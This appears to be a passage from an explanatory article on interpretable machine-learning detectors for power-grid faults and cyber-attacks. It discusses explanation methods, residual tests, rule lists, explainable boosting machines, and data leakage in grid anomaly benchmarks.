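Fung and colleagues averaged the raw errors, saliency maps and LEMNA, with extra weight on the last two for actuators. The combined ranking beat each of the three at most time steps. It worked best 25 to 50 seconds after detection, which is an acceptable delay for an operator who has ten minutes to handle an alert.

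The researchers also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems, two of them in electricity, how accurate a ranking has to be. They rated hypothetical lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of five parts scored 4.14 if it missed the altered part in 10% of attacks, 2.57 if it missed it in 30%, and 1.57 if it missed it in half. At SWaT, the LSTM detector's error rate was roughly 30% with the best combined ranking and roughly 50% with raw errors. A list of all 34 parts, which would never miss the altered one, scored only 2.43. The sample is tiny, but the answers suggest that a short list with frequent misses and a complete list both have limited use.

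Attackers can also manipulate explanations, so a harmless-looking chart doesn't rule out an attack.

Later in 2024, researchers at the University of Bristol presented a system called WaXAI and also tested it on SWaT data. According to Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, it combines a detector called ECOD, which looks for statistically extreme readings, with a neural network detector called DeepSVDD. Together, they caught all but one of 41 attacks in 946,722 records. ECOD caught more attacks, while DeepSVDD raised fewer false alarms and caught attacks that ECOD missed. The team added SHAP, LIME and two other explanation methods, but one of these, Integrated Gradients, needs gradients and so couldn't be applied to ECOD.

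Catching 40 of 41 attacks is a good detection result, but an engineer can't judge from it whether to trust the explanations. Neither Communications of the ACM nor the University of Bristol reports how often the explanations named the altered part, although the SWaT dataset records which part was altered. The university says the team was developing a score for the "perceived correctness and confidence" of explanations, but a wrong explanation that looked plausible could do well on perceived correctness.

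Another approach is to change the detector. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* describes a project with Carnegie Mellon University, where Fung and colleagues did their work. The project's detector learns relationships only between physically connected parts, and it detects attacks about as well as leading alternatives. That could make a disturbance easier to trace to its source, because the detector can't rely on chance correlations between unconnected equipment.

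### Looking for false alarms in the explanations

If a detector's explanation doesn't fit its decision, the decision itself might be wrong. ExCYDER, the Iowa State University system in *Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks*, uses this idea to sort alerts. For each alert, it extracts the decision rules that led to the model's output and compares them with the inputs that have the largest SHAP values. A consistency score combines three measures:

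- **Overlap:** how many inputs appear in both the rules and the top SHAP values.
- **Direction:** whether the SHAP values push the output the same way as the rules do.
- **Coverage:** how much of the total SHAP importance belongs to the shared inputs.

The system labels an alert "verified" if the score is at least 50% and "unverified" otherwise. In a seven-minute simulation with 250 samples of network traffic, 121 of them malicious, the average score was 44.6% and the system left 45.5% of alerts unverified, equivalent to 55 out of 121.

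Most of the "unverified" alerts are probably real attacks, though an operator could easily take the label to mean "probably false". The team's earlier work reported a precision above 99% for the detector. At 99%, about one of the 121 alerts would be false, so at least 54 of the 55 unverified alerts would be real attacks. The label can't be a useful marker of false alarms in a test with so few of them.

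On a working network, where attacks are rare, precision would probably be far lower, so the "unverified" label could flag more false alarms. The illustrative detector raises 510 alerts a day, ten of them true. If ExCYDER's check left 45.5% of the true alerts unverified, as in the simulation, and 90% of the false ones, setting aside the unverified alerts would remove 450 false alarms but also four or five of the ten real events. If the check also left 45.5% of the false alerts unverified, the label would not help distinguish true alerts from false ones. *Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks* doesn't report how many unverified alerts were false, so the label remains untested as a way to filter out false alarms.

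The low scores may instead come from how the check works. SHAP covers all of LightGBM's trees, whereas a short set of rules may describe only part of the calculation. The score could also drop if the rules used one of two closely related traffic measurements and SHAP credited the other. Because the rules and the SHAP values come from the same model, they can agree completely on a wrong decision. For example, a harmless but unusual burst of traffic could produce a false alarm with a high consistency score.

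Floreale and colleagues had more success with photographs of insulators, partly because their classifiers made more mistakes. They trained two neural networks to sort about 17,000 drone images of insulator shells into healthy, broken and damaged by flashover (an electric arc across the surface). Both networks were about 91% accurate overall. The researchers then used Grad-CAM to produce heat maps showing which parts of each image had most influenced the network. A second model learned the usual patterns in heat maps of correct classifications, with known mistakes as counterexamples, and flagged unusual heat maps for a person to review.

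The second model flagged 11% to 19% of the images that the networks had labelled as broken or flashover, depending on the network and the type of damage. The networks had misclassified 48% to 64% of the flagged images. Their overall error rates for these labels were 13% to 23%, so images with odd heat maps were roughly two to four times as likely as average to be misclassified. If reviewers corrected every mistake among the flagged images, accuracy on all images with these labels would rise by 6 to 10 percentage points.

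The same improvement would help ExCYDER only a little in its simulation. If 1% of all alerts are false and alerts with odd explanations are four times as likely to be false as the average alert, 96% of the alerts with odd explanations are still true.

The insulator method also missed most of the mistakes, with a recall of 24% to 44%, and results varied widely between test rounds because each contained few errors. In one round, the network labelled 49 images as flashover and got 16 of them wrong. A strict threshold flagged three of the mistakes and no correct images, while a loose one flagged ten mistakes and ten correct images. Some mistakes had ordinary heat maps. For example, the network labelled a healthy shell as flashover because of a stain that looked like arc damage, and the heat map correctly showed the stain.

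Floreale and colleagues also tried flagging images whose explanations did badly on the deletion test. This was usually less precise, and for one combination of network and damage it sent 92% of the images to reviewers.

The odd heat maps also revealed a problem that would not show up in accuracy figures. One network correctly labelled a shell as flashover, but the heat map highlighted the printed ID tag instead of the damage, which glare made hard to see. A reviewer would have no label to correct, but the developers would know to check whether the network relied on ID tags in other images.

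## Detectors that engineers can read directly

Control rooms already use the residual test in state estimation, an anomaly detector that an engineer can check by hand. It compares each measurement with the value that circuit laws and the other measurements imply. Newer readable detectors learn from data, but they take forms simple enough to follow without a post-hoc explanation, such as a short decision tree or a few curves.

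### The residual test

State estimation needs more measurements than unknowns. The unknowns, together called the state, are the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus. Circuit laws supply a function h that turns any state x into the measurements it would produce. Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, set out the usual procedure. The program searches for the state x̂ whose computed measurements come closest to the real ones, z. The gap that remains is the residual:

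r = z − h(x̂)

The program then squares the residuals and adds them up, giving precise meters more weight than rough ones:

J = Σ r_i² / σ_i²

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of meter i's ordinary error. If the data contain only ordinary errors that follow a bell curve, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. The alarm threshold comes from that distribution, typically at a confidence level of 95% or 99%, according to *Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment for False Data Injection Attacks Considering Moving Target Defences* (2022).

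In a hypothetical example, three meters measure the same flow on one line, each with a σ of 2 megawatts. They read 100, 101 and 130 megawatts. The flow is the only unknown, so the best estimate is the average, 110.3 megawatts.

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Residual (MW) | r²/σ² | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −10.3 | 26.7 | 6.3 |
| B | 101 | −9.3 | 21.8 | 5.7 |
| C | 130 | 19.7 | 96.7 | 12.0 |

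J is about 145, well above the 99% threshold of 9.21 for two degrees of freedom, so the data almost certainly contain a bad reading. All three meter readings differ from the estimate because the reading from C has raised the average by about 10 megawatts.

To find the faulty meter, the program divides the size of each residual by that residual's standard deviation. The standard deviation here is σ√(1 − 1/3), or 1.63, because each meter's own reading makes up a third of the estimate the program compares it with. The division doesn't change the ranking of the meters in this example, but it can on a real grid, because a meter with few others nearby pulls the estimate towards its own reading and may have a small residual even when it is badly wrong.

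*Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (2021) explains that the normalised residual of a good reading should follow a standard bell curve. A value above 3 would therefore be rare, and meter C's is 12.0. When the program removes C and repeats the calculation, the estimate becomes 100.5 and J drops to 0.125, far below the new threshold of 6.63. The engineer can now report that meter C reads about 30 megawatts too high and show the arithmetic.

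The test still raises false alarms. At the 99% confidence level, one in a hundred runs with no bad data exceeds the threshold, so an estimator that runs once a minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day.

### Errors that agree with each other

The residual test works only if there are other measurements to check the bad one against. With only meters A and C, the two normalised residuals would be equal, and the engineer would know that one meter was wrong but not which. With a single meter, there would be no residual to test.

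Two bad meters can even make a good one look faulty. Suppose the true flow is 100 megawatts and the three meters read 100, 130 and 131. The healthy meter then has the largest normalised residual, 12.5, so the program would remove its reading. The calculation is easy to follow, but a technician relying on it would go to the wrong meter.

If an attacker adds 30 megawatts to all three readings, the estimate rises by 30 and the residuals stay exactly as they were. The same trick works on a whole grid. In the linear approximation that engineers often use for speed, the measurements are z = Hx + e, where H is a matrix that describes the grid and e is the error. The attacker chooses a false shift c in the state and adds Hc to the measurements. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

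z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. In practice, the attacker alters the flows on neighbouring lines too, so that power still balances at every bus. Sayghe and colleagues describe early work that assumed control of at least m − n + 1 meters, which in the three-meter case means all of them. The attacker also needs to know H, but several studies in the survey estimated it from intercepted measurements alone.

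*Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) cites this weakness as a reason to use detectors that learn from past measurements, including graph neural networks. A learned detector can flag an unusual set of readings even when the readings obey every circuit law. But unless the learned model is itself readable, the engineer can no longer follow the detector's decision through simple arithmetic.

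### Trees and rule lists

*Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) describes how engineers have used decision trees in grid planning for decades to separate secure operating conditions from insecure ones. The engineers simulate many conditions offline, fit a tree to the results, and use its branches as rules for running the grid.

A rule list is a tree with one long branch. An illustrative list for PMU data and control-room logs might be:

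1. If a voltage is below 0.7 of its rated value and the current is more than twice normal, report a short circuit.
2. Otherwise, if a breaker opened without a relay trip or an operator's command, report a possible cyber-attack.
3. Otherwise, if the voltage angle jumped within a second of a logged switching operation, report nothing.
4. Otherwise, if the frequency moved by more than 0.05 hertz in a second, report a disturbance.

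The program stops at the first rule that fits, so an engineer who sees an alert from rule 4 also knows that no switching was logged at the time of an angle jump. By reading the list, engineers can find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. For example, an attacker could falsify angle readings just after a routine switching operation, and rule 3 would suppress the alert. An engineer who spotted this could limit rule 3 to the substation where the switching took place.

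*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained a single decision tree to imitate a more complicated controller that chooses how to connect lines at substations. The tree's first splits test how particular buses are connected, and engineers can translate them into operating rules. However, the tree allowed an overload above 1.2 times the limit in one test scenario, and the paper suggests that it may not represent small changes on the grid finely enough. A detector built as a tree has a similar weakness. For example, rule 1 can give different verdicts for voltages of 0.699 and 0.701 but treats 0.701 and 1.00 as equally healthy.

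Some trees keep learning from live data. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) reviews several that use Hoeffding trees, which keep running counts rather than storing every reading. Such a tree adds a question only when that question outperforms the next-best one by more than

ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of readings so far, R is the range of the performance measure, and δ is the accepted chance of picking the wrong question. If R is 1 and δ is one in ten million, the lead has to exceed 0.09 after 1,000 readings but only 0.03 after 10,000, which a PMU reporting 30 times a second supplies in less than six minutes. The formula assumes independent readings, however, and consecutive PMU readings are nearly identical, so the tree may be less certain than the formula implies.

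One detector in the review combines a Hoeffding tree with two programs that detect changes in the data. Its developers tested it on power-system faults, commands injected to open breakers, and replayed recordings of faults, and reported an accuracy above 98% in two-class classification. The tree can adapt when the grid changes, but the tests at its branches may then differ from those an engineer approved. The company would have to save each version and have someone read it again.

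### Scores that add up

A sparse linear score multiplies a few inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In a hypothetical detector, low voltage adds 2 points, high current adds 3, and a switching operation logged in the last two seconds subtracts 4. The detector raises an alert at 4 points or more. Low voltage and high current together score 5 and trigger an alert, but the same readings just after a switching operation score 1 and do not.

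*Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* uses similar linear models to assess risk rather than raise alerts. It fits a separate model for each critical contingency (a failure that the grid might not withstand). This could help with readability, since a straight line may separate safe from unsafe conditions for one failure but not for all failures together.

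The weights are easy to misread when inputs move together. If the voltage at one bus has a weight of +5 and the voltage at the next bus has −4, the pair acts much like a single voltage with a weight of +1, because the two voltages rise and fall together. An engineer who looks at the −4 alone might wrongly conclude that a high voltage at the second bus is reassuring.

A linear score also fails when both very high and very low values of an input indicate an anomaly. Akhtar, Atiq and colleagues (2024), in *Novel glassbox based explainable boosting machine for fault detection*, simulated faults at the middle of a transmission line and recorded the current and voltage on each of its three phases. The currents stayed near zero without a fault and swung between about −750 and 750 during one. Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so if a large positive current raises the fault score,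 a large negative one lowers it. It missed 58% of the faults. Using the absolute value of each current would remove this particular obstacle.

### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) replaces each weight with a curve, so a reading can be suspicious at both ends of its range. The general formula, as *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided diagnosis of multiple sclerosis* gives it for a medical use, is

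g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

For a detector, E[y] is the probability p of a fault. The function g converts it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that the terms can be added. β₀ is the starting level, each f_i is a curve for one input, and each f_ij is a heatmap for a pair of inputs.

*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the program learns the curves in rotation. All of them start flat. The program fits a very small decision tree to the remaining error using only the first input, adds a fraction of the result to that input's curve, and moves on to the next input. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times. Each finished curve is a sum of small trees on one input, so it works as a lookup table. The program also picks the pairs of inputs that reduce the error most and learns a heatmap for each pair.

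In an illustrative alert, the program looks up three readings and one pair.

| Term | Reading | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | | −5.0 |
| Current | 2.4 times normal | +3.2 |
| Voltage | 0.82 of rated value | +1.5 |
| Rate of change of frequency | Near zero | −0.4 |
| Current and voltage together | As above | +1.9 |
| **Total** | | **1.2** |

A total of 1.2 converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or 77%. Without the last contribution, the total would be −0.7 and the probability 33%, so the combination of high current and low voltage made a fault more likely than not. The detector itself added these numbers to reach its result, whereas the bars in a SHAP chart of a neural network, which might look much the same, come from a separate calculation. The engineer can also open the curve for current and see whether 2.4 times normal lies on a steep stretch, where a slightly lower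 reading would have changed the result, or on a plateau.

Akhtar and colleagues trained an EBM on their six currents and voltages, and it misclassified only 13 of about 2,400 test points. The voltages are an example of why pairs of inputs matter. In the simulation, a voltage near zero indicated a fault, but if the inputs are momentary values of the wave, a healthy voltage also passes through zero many times a second. No two phases of a healthy line are at zero together, because when one is at zero, the other two are at about 87% of their peak. A heatmap of two voltages can therefore mark the region where both are near zero, which neither voltage's curve could do alone.

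The study makes little use of this. It reports a separate chart of feature importance and concludes that variations in current and voltage are pivotal. Current and voltage were the model's only inputs, so an engineer would learn more from the curves.

Transformers suit EBM-style models because engineers already judge them by a few gases that dissolve in the oil as the insulation breaks down. *Explainable Fault Diagnosis of Oil-Immersed Transformers* (2024) gives each gas its own curve and adds terms for gases acting together. An engineer can read the curves to see how the model works in general, or look up one transformer's gases to see which led to its diagnosis.

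A curve can be easy to read and still make no physical sense. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses EBMs to control turbines, warns that expert knowledge won't necessarily support a model's explanations. In an invented example, the curve for a transformer's oil temperature rises up to 85 degrees and then falls, because the hottest transformers in the training data were all new ones on test. An engineer would see the dip and could flatten it. In a neural network, the same flaw might stay hidden until an old transformer overheated without an alert. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* points out that such local edits aren't possible even in linear regression, where changing a weight affects every reading. The company would have to retest the detector after an edit, because the program learned the other curves alongside the faulty one.

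Like SHAP, an EBM can divide importance among correlated inputs. If 20 neighbouring voltages rise and fall together, each may have an almost flat curve even if the detector depends heavily on them as a group.

### Building in the physics of the grid

Trees and EBMs learn from data alone, so they can pick up patterns that contradict circuit laws. Physics-informed detectors reduce this risk by including the laws in the model. Sadric and colleagues report that this also improves performance and reduces the training data needed.

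The laws can enter as a penalty during training. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) trains graph neural networks to minimise

L = λ_data · L_data + λ_phy · (L_P + L_Q)

L_data measures errors on the training data. L_P and L_Q measure violations of Kirchhoff's laws, such as the requirement that the current flowing into a bus equal the current flowing out. The weights are 1 and 0.2, so the network can still break the laws slightly if this improves its fit to the data.

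A hard constraint forces a model's predictions to obey a physical law. In *KCLNet*, Dogoulis, Tit and Cordy (2025) predict power flows with a graph neural network, then move its output to the nearest values that satisfy Kirchhoff's current law. For example, if the network predicts 50 amperes flowing into a bus and 30 and 17 flowing out, 3 amperes are missing. The nearest balanced values are 49 in, and 31 and 18 out. They report no violations of the law and competitive accuracy. KCLNet is not a detector, but a company could compare its predictions with meter readings and display the residuals.

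Neither method makes the network readable. The engineer knows that its outputs obey the physical laws, roughly or exactly, but not how it computed them. Physics-informed neural networks, ordinary neural networks and XGBoost are all black-box models, so an engineer would still need a post-hoc explanation, although *Robust Fault Detection and Classification in Power Systems* (2026) lists all three among its "interpretable models".

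Physics helps an engineer more when the alert itself includes a physical quantity. For example, anyone with a diagram of the substation can check an alert that reads "The flows at this bus are out of balance by 12 megawatts" (an invented figure). The rules Dahm and colleagues wrote for their reactor were of this type. Like the residual test, such checks fail to detect an attacker who keeps the false readings in balance.

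*Power Interpretable Causal ODE Networks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that is meant to detect an anomaly and identify its type and origin in one step. The model uses differential equations, which describe how fast each quantity changes, and information about which quantities affect which others. Type and origin are the first two things an operator would ask about, but the origin the model identifies needs testing against known fault locations, as any feature attribution does.

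The residual test also adapts better to changes in the grid's layout, because state estimation takes breaker positions as an input and its equations change as soon as a line goes out of service. Jopri and colleagues warn that explanations developed for one layout may no longer be valid after the grid is reconfigured. The same applies to a tree or an EBM. For example, a rule that treats a flow of 400 megawatts on one line as suspicious may be wrong once the parallel line is switched off and its power shifts to the first line.

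### Comparing an event with earlier cases

Engineers often diagnose a fault by recalling a similar one, and prototype networks work in a comparable way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) explains that one part of the network converts the input into a list of numbers, which the network compares with the lists for a few typical cases, or prototypes, that it found during training. An engineer might see a photograph of an insulator beside one of the broken insulator it most resembles.

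At least one version, Semi-ProtoPNet, is designed to classify defective structures on distribution grids and is cited in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025). Engineers can only partly read its comparisons, because the network measures similarity between lists of unlabelled numbers. Two photographs might match because both insulators are cracked or because both have glare on the same side. In the insulator study by Floreale and colleagues, one network seemed to rely on a printed ID tag. If a prototype network did the same, engineers could miss the mistake because a prototype with a similar tag would look like a convincing match.

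A concept network first estimates concepts that people have defined, such as "cracked shell" or "burn marks", and bases its decision on them. If it mislabels a stain as a burn mark, the reviewer can correct that concept and see whether the decision changes. The survey describes methods that store such corrections for reuse and others that have people review only the concepts with the least certain estimates. People must first label the concepts in the training images, which adds work for companies that already lack labelled faults. Grid applications appear to be scarce.

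### When a readable model stops being readable

Size is the most obvious limit. A tree four questions deep has at most 16 endings, which an engineer could read in a few minutes. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024. An operator could still check the reason for each alert, since it would have ten conditions or fewer, but nobody could review the whole tree for gaps like the one in rule 3. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* also tested a random forest, which matched the single tree when running the simulated grid but was vastly larger. The paper recommends the single tree for operators.

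EBMs also get larger as they use more signals. Akhtar and colleagues allowed ten pairs, so their model has six curves and up to ten heatmaps, which would fit on a few pages. A detector that used all 24 signals from four PMUs would have 24 curves and 276 possible pairs. Developers can keep only the most useful pairs, and an alert can list only its largest terms if it also gives the total of the rest.

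A simple model can still be hard to interpret if its inputs are obscure. Engineers immediately understand some engineered features, such as "depth of the voltage dip". But an alert that reads "+2.1 for wavelet energy in band 3" (an invented example) gives the operator nothing to check, even though the sum is just as easy to follow. Developers can choose features that protection engineers already use, but they have to test on each task whether this reduces accuracy.

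Readable models work poorly on raw waveforms without engineered features. A disturbance recorder that takes 24,000 samples a second produces 4,800 inputs in a fifth of a second. An EBM would need a separate curve for each input, and the curve for sample 512 would mean little, because a fault can begin at any moment and shift the whole pattern. Convolutional networks avoid this problem by searching for the same shape at every position. *Generalization of Graph Neural Network Models for Distribution Grid Fault Detection* (2025) notes the promise of deep networks that learn patterns directly from raw or lightly processed data. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) treats linear models and small decision trees as readable and uses post-hoc explanations for other models.

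Images pose the same difficulty because a single pixel means nothing on its own. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, researchers applied an EBM to satellite images of storm clouds, but only after turning the images into features. For power-line inspection, developers mostly use deep networks with heat maps, which can be imprecise. In *Diffusion-augmented YOLO26-Swin cascaded framework with hybrid SHAP-CAM for autonomous power grid inspection*, two of the three heat-map methods highlighted areas larger than the damage on the insulator.

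A readable model matters more for streams of measurements than for photographs. A reviewer can look at a photograph of an insulator and see whether it is broken, but an operator can't check an alert about 900 PMU readings at a glance. Those readings are also easier than photographs to turn into a few familiar quantities that a tree or an EBM can use.

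## Whether readable models lose accuracy

The best readable models usually come close to the best black boxes in accuracy on tables of meaningful measurements. Deep networks have a clearer advantage on raw waveforms and photographs. The evidence on grid attacks is weak because the usual tests let models memorise recordings. A leading black-box model did only slightly better than guessing when researchers tested it on recordings that were not in its training data.

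### What the trade-off claim says

Let F be the set of all models a developer could build for a task, R the readable ones among them, and A(f) the accuracy of model f on new data. The cost of readability is

Δ = max A(f) over F − max A(f) over R

The accuracy loss Δ can't be negative, because the best readable model also belongs to F. But it can be zero, so a grid company learns very little from knowing that a trade-off exists in this sense. It is more useful to test whether Δ is large enough to change how many events a detector catches.

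Developers don't know the best model in either set. They train on limited data, and a flexible model may learn quirks of the training data that don't recur. A readable model can therefore be more accurate than a black box in practice, even though Δ can't be negative.

Small gaps are also hard to measure when labelled events are scarce. One of the studies that Hu and Cheng cite had only 57 labelled events. If all 57 were in the test set, each would account for 1.75 percentage points of recall, so a two-point gap between detectors would be a difference of about one event.

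### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against the trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if an explanation matched a black box on every input, it would itself be a readable model with the same outputs, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. Her argument applies most directly to surrogates and LIME, which approximate the detector, and less to SHAP, which only divides the detector's score among the input features.

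Rudin says complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the inputs are structured and meaningful. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. She adds that readability can improve accuracy over time, because people who can see how a model works notice errors in the data and fix them.

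Rudin also argues that a readable model is likely to exist among the many that are almost equally accurate. For a small tolerance ε, these models form the set

{f in F : A(f) ≥ max A − ε}

The Rashomon set is the set of models that are about equally accurate on the same data. This set should be large for grid data because many measurements are nearly redundant. If 20 neighbouring voltages rise and fall together, a detector could use any one of them, or any average of them, and flag almost the same events. Some of these detectors would combine all 20 voltages in a complicated way, but others would need only one.

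A large set of near-best models is likely to include a readable one, but this isn't guaranteed. If the boundary between faults and normal operation is complicated and the data have little noise, all the near-best models may be complicated too. The only way to find out is to train some readable models and test them.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, organisations should not deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version of her proposal would only require them to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A grid company could include this reporting requirement in its purchasing contracts without waiting for a law.

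### Raw signals and the cost of features

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as a voltage or a person's age. It doesn't cover raw waveforms and photographs, where convolutional networks are more accurate.

Engineers can narrow the gap by turning a waveform into features, such as the depth and duration of a voltage dip. But they have to design, program and test each feature, and may have to revise it when new equipment changes the signals. Features also discard information. A detector that uses only the depth and duration of dips could miss an oscillation that never takes the voltage low enough to count as a dip. Hand-designed features, like a recorder's fixed triggers, work best for problems that engineers have anticipated.

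Rudin accepts that readable models can take more effort to build, and thinks high stakes justify it. Deep networks have requirements of their own, including more training data and a separate explanation method that must itself be tested. Engineers can also use a deep network to improve a readable model, by studying the events that only the network detects and adding a feature that captures them. If there are no such events, the company has little reason to deploy the network.

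### Comparisons on tables

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared additive models, the family that includes EBMs, with commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular benchmark datasets. They tuned the models, used cross-validation, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A grid company can therefore expect a small accuracy gap on its own tables, but it still has to measure the gap because the benchmarks were general-purpose.

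Some comparisons on energy data exaggerate the accuracy gap between readable and complex models because of how people labelled the data. In *Balancing Performance and Fairness in Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Niyonkuru, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) studied diesel generators at telecom sites in Cameroon. Their best model, LightGBM, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.99. Ensembles such as LightGBM consistently beat simpler models, including logistic regression, which looks like a clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

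But the labels came from a small decision tree that marked a record as an anomaly if a generator used fuel without running, ran for more than 24 hours in a day, or used more fuel than a regional limit. LightGBM had to learn these rules from examples, and SHAP ranked fuel consumption rate and daily running time as its most important inputs. The original tree would score 1.00 on the same labels, and an engineer could read it in a minute. The study shows that boosted trees can recover thresholds, but it can't show that they find faults the rules would miss.

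*AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which presents a dataset for monitoring water quality, reports that when thresholds on the inputs determined the labels, random forest and XGBoost both scored above 0.99 in macro-F1, while logistic regression scored 0.80. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Logistic regression did worse because it can't represent a sudden step at a threshold. A rule list is also readable and consists of such steps, so a comparison that used logistic regression as its only readable model would make a limitation of logistic regression look like a limitation of readable models in general.

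### Benchmarks that flattered deep detectors

Research on anomalies in time series has had two further problems: easy test data and lenient scoring. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress* (Wu and Keogh, 2021) showed that a single line of code could find the anomalies in many popular test series, for example by flagging any reading that differs sharply from the one before. Wu and Keogh also found mislabelled anomalies, series with unrealistically many anomalies, and a tendency for anomalies to occur near the end of a series, so a detector could score better simply by favouring the end.

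The lenient scoring is called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one moment of an anomaly, the scorer counts every moment of that anomaly as detected. Suppose a 1,000-second recording contains one 100-second attack, and a detector flags 5% of the seconds at random. It has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one second of the attack, and on average it also flags 45 normal seconds.

| Scoring method | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
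|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each second separately | 5 | 45 | 95 | 0.07 |
| With point adjustment | 100 | 45 | 0 | 0.82 |

The program uses no information about attacks, yet its adjusted score looks respectable. Point adjustment has a sensible rationale, because an operator needs only one alert per attack. But it counts one lucky flag as 100 true positives, while each falsely flagged second counts as only one false positive. Counting alerts instead would give the program one true alert and about 45 false ones, a precision of about 2%.

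*Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) criticised this scoring and compared deep detectors with simple baselines. It found that leading deep detectors had effectively learned linear mappings, which much simpler methods could provide. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark with cleaned-up data and more reliable scoring. Simple architectures and statistical methods often did better on this benchmark than elaborate networks.

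Simple methods can still be hard to interpret. Principal component analysis, a common baseline, learns which combinations of readings usually occur and flags readings that don't fit them. This resembles the residual test in linear state estimation, except that the normal combinations come from past data rather than circuit laws. With 24 signals, each signal's reconstructed value can depend on all 24 readings, so a full description takes 576 weights. An engineer can check the arithmetic but would struggle to say what the weights mean.

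Better benchmarks have not removed these problems from industrial data. In *AquaSense-ICS*, the sensors record every one or two seconds, so consecutive rows are almost identical. A random split puts the neighbours of most test rows in the training set, and a model can do well by matching test rows to these near-copies. On the dataset's current release, a random forest had a macro-F1 of 0.976 with a random split, but 0.341 when the training data came from an earlier period than the test data. The second figure comes from a single run, and conditions may have changed between the two periods, so leakage may not account for the whole drop. But a detector installed in industry also has to work on data recorded after its training period.

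### Attack or natural disturbance?

The same kind of leak affects the best-known public dataset for telling attacks from natural disturbances, a set of laboratory recordings from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Alihodžić and colleagues combined its 15 files and split the rows 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets, keeping the class proportions the same. Their results seem to show a steep trade-off.

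| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.58 |
| Support vector machine | 0.61 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.79 |
| Random forest | 0.89 |
| Extra Trees | 0.91 |

Alihodžić and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to search for better subsets of the inputs, reducing 112 electrical measurements to about 27. Average macro-F1 rose slightly, from 0.912 to 0.921. They describe the result as compact and interpretable. An engineer would have fewer measurements to consider, but the model is still a black box.

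*Evolving Explainable AI for Power Quality Disturbance Detection and Interpretation* (2026) reports similar results for the same kind of testbed data after a random 80:20 split. A random forest was 92% accurate with either the full set of inputs or a reduced set. A nearest-neighbours model, which copies the labels of the most similar training rows, was 84% accurate. This method works well when the training set contains near-copies of the test rows.

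Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, measured how much these near-copies matter. They used the same tuned LightGBM model throughout and changed only how the rows were split between the training and test sets.

| How the researchers chose the test rows | Test rows with a near-copy in training | LightGBM's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
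| At random from all rows | 45.8% | 0.905 |
| At random within each file | 46.0% | 0.906 |
| Whole files held out | 5.0% | 0.594 |

Guessing at random in proportion to the class sizes would score about 0.50, so LightGBM's lead over guessing shrank from about 0.40 to 0.09. Choosing new settings for the held-out files recovered only about 0.01.

The near-copies exist because each file appears to be a continuous recording thinned to about one row in 100. Islam and Shihavuddin found that the advantage of having a similar row in the training data faded over about 2.5 of the remaining rows. That is 250 original samples, or about two seconds at the testbed's 120 samples a second. A detector on a working grid would never have labelled data from the two seconds before and after the event it was judging.

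Most of the loss came from natural events, more than half of which LightGBM labelled as attacks in the held-out files. At that rate, the security team would receive more than 500 false reports in the earlier example of a year with 1,000 natural disturbances and five attacks.

The leak also distorts comparisons between models. Across five families of conventional models, the benefit from near-copies differed by a factor of 27, and those that benefited most tended to have the highest scores on the random split. Islam and Shihavuddin conclude that this split ranks models by their capacity to exploit the leak. A large collection of trees can come close to storing individual rows, which logistic regression can't do because it has only one weight per input. Much of the apparent gap between logistic regression and Extra Trees may therefore come from memorised rows rather than better recognition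 of attacks.

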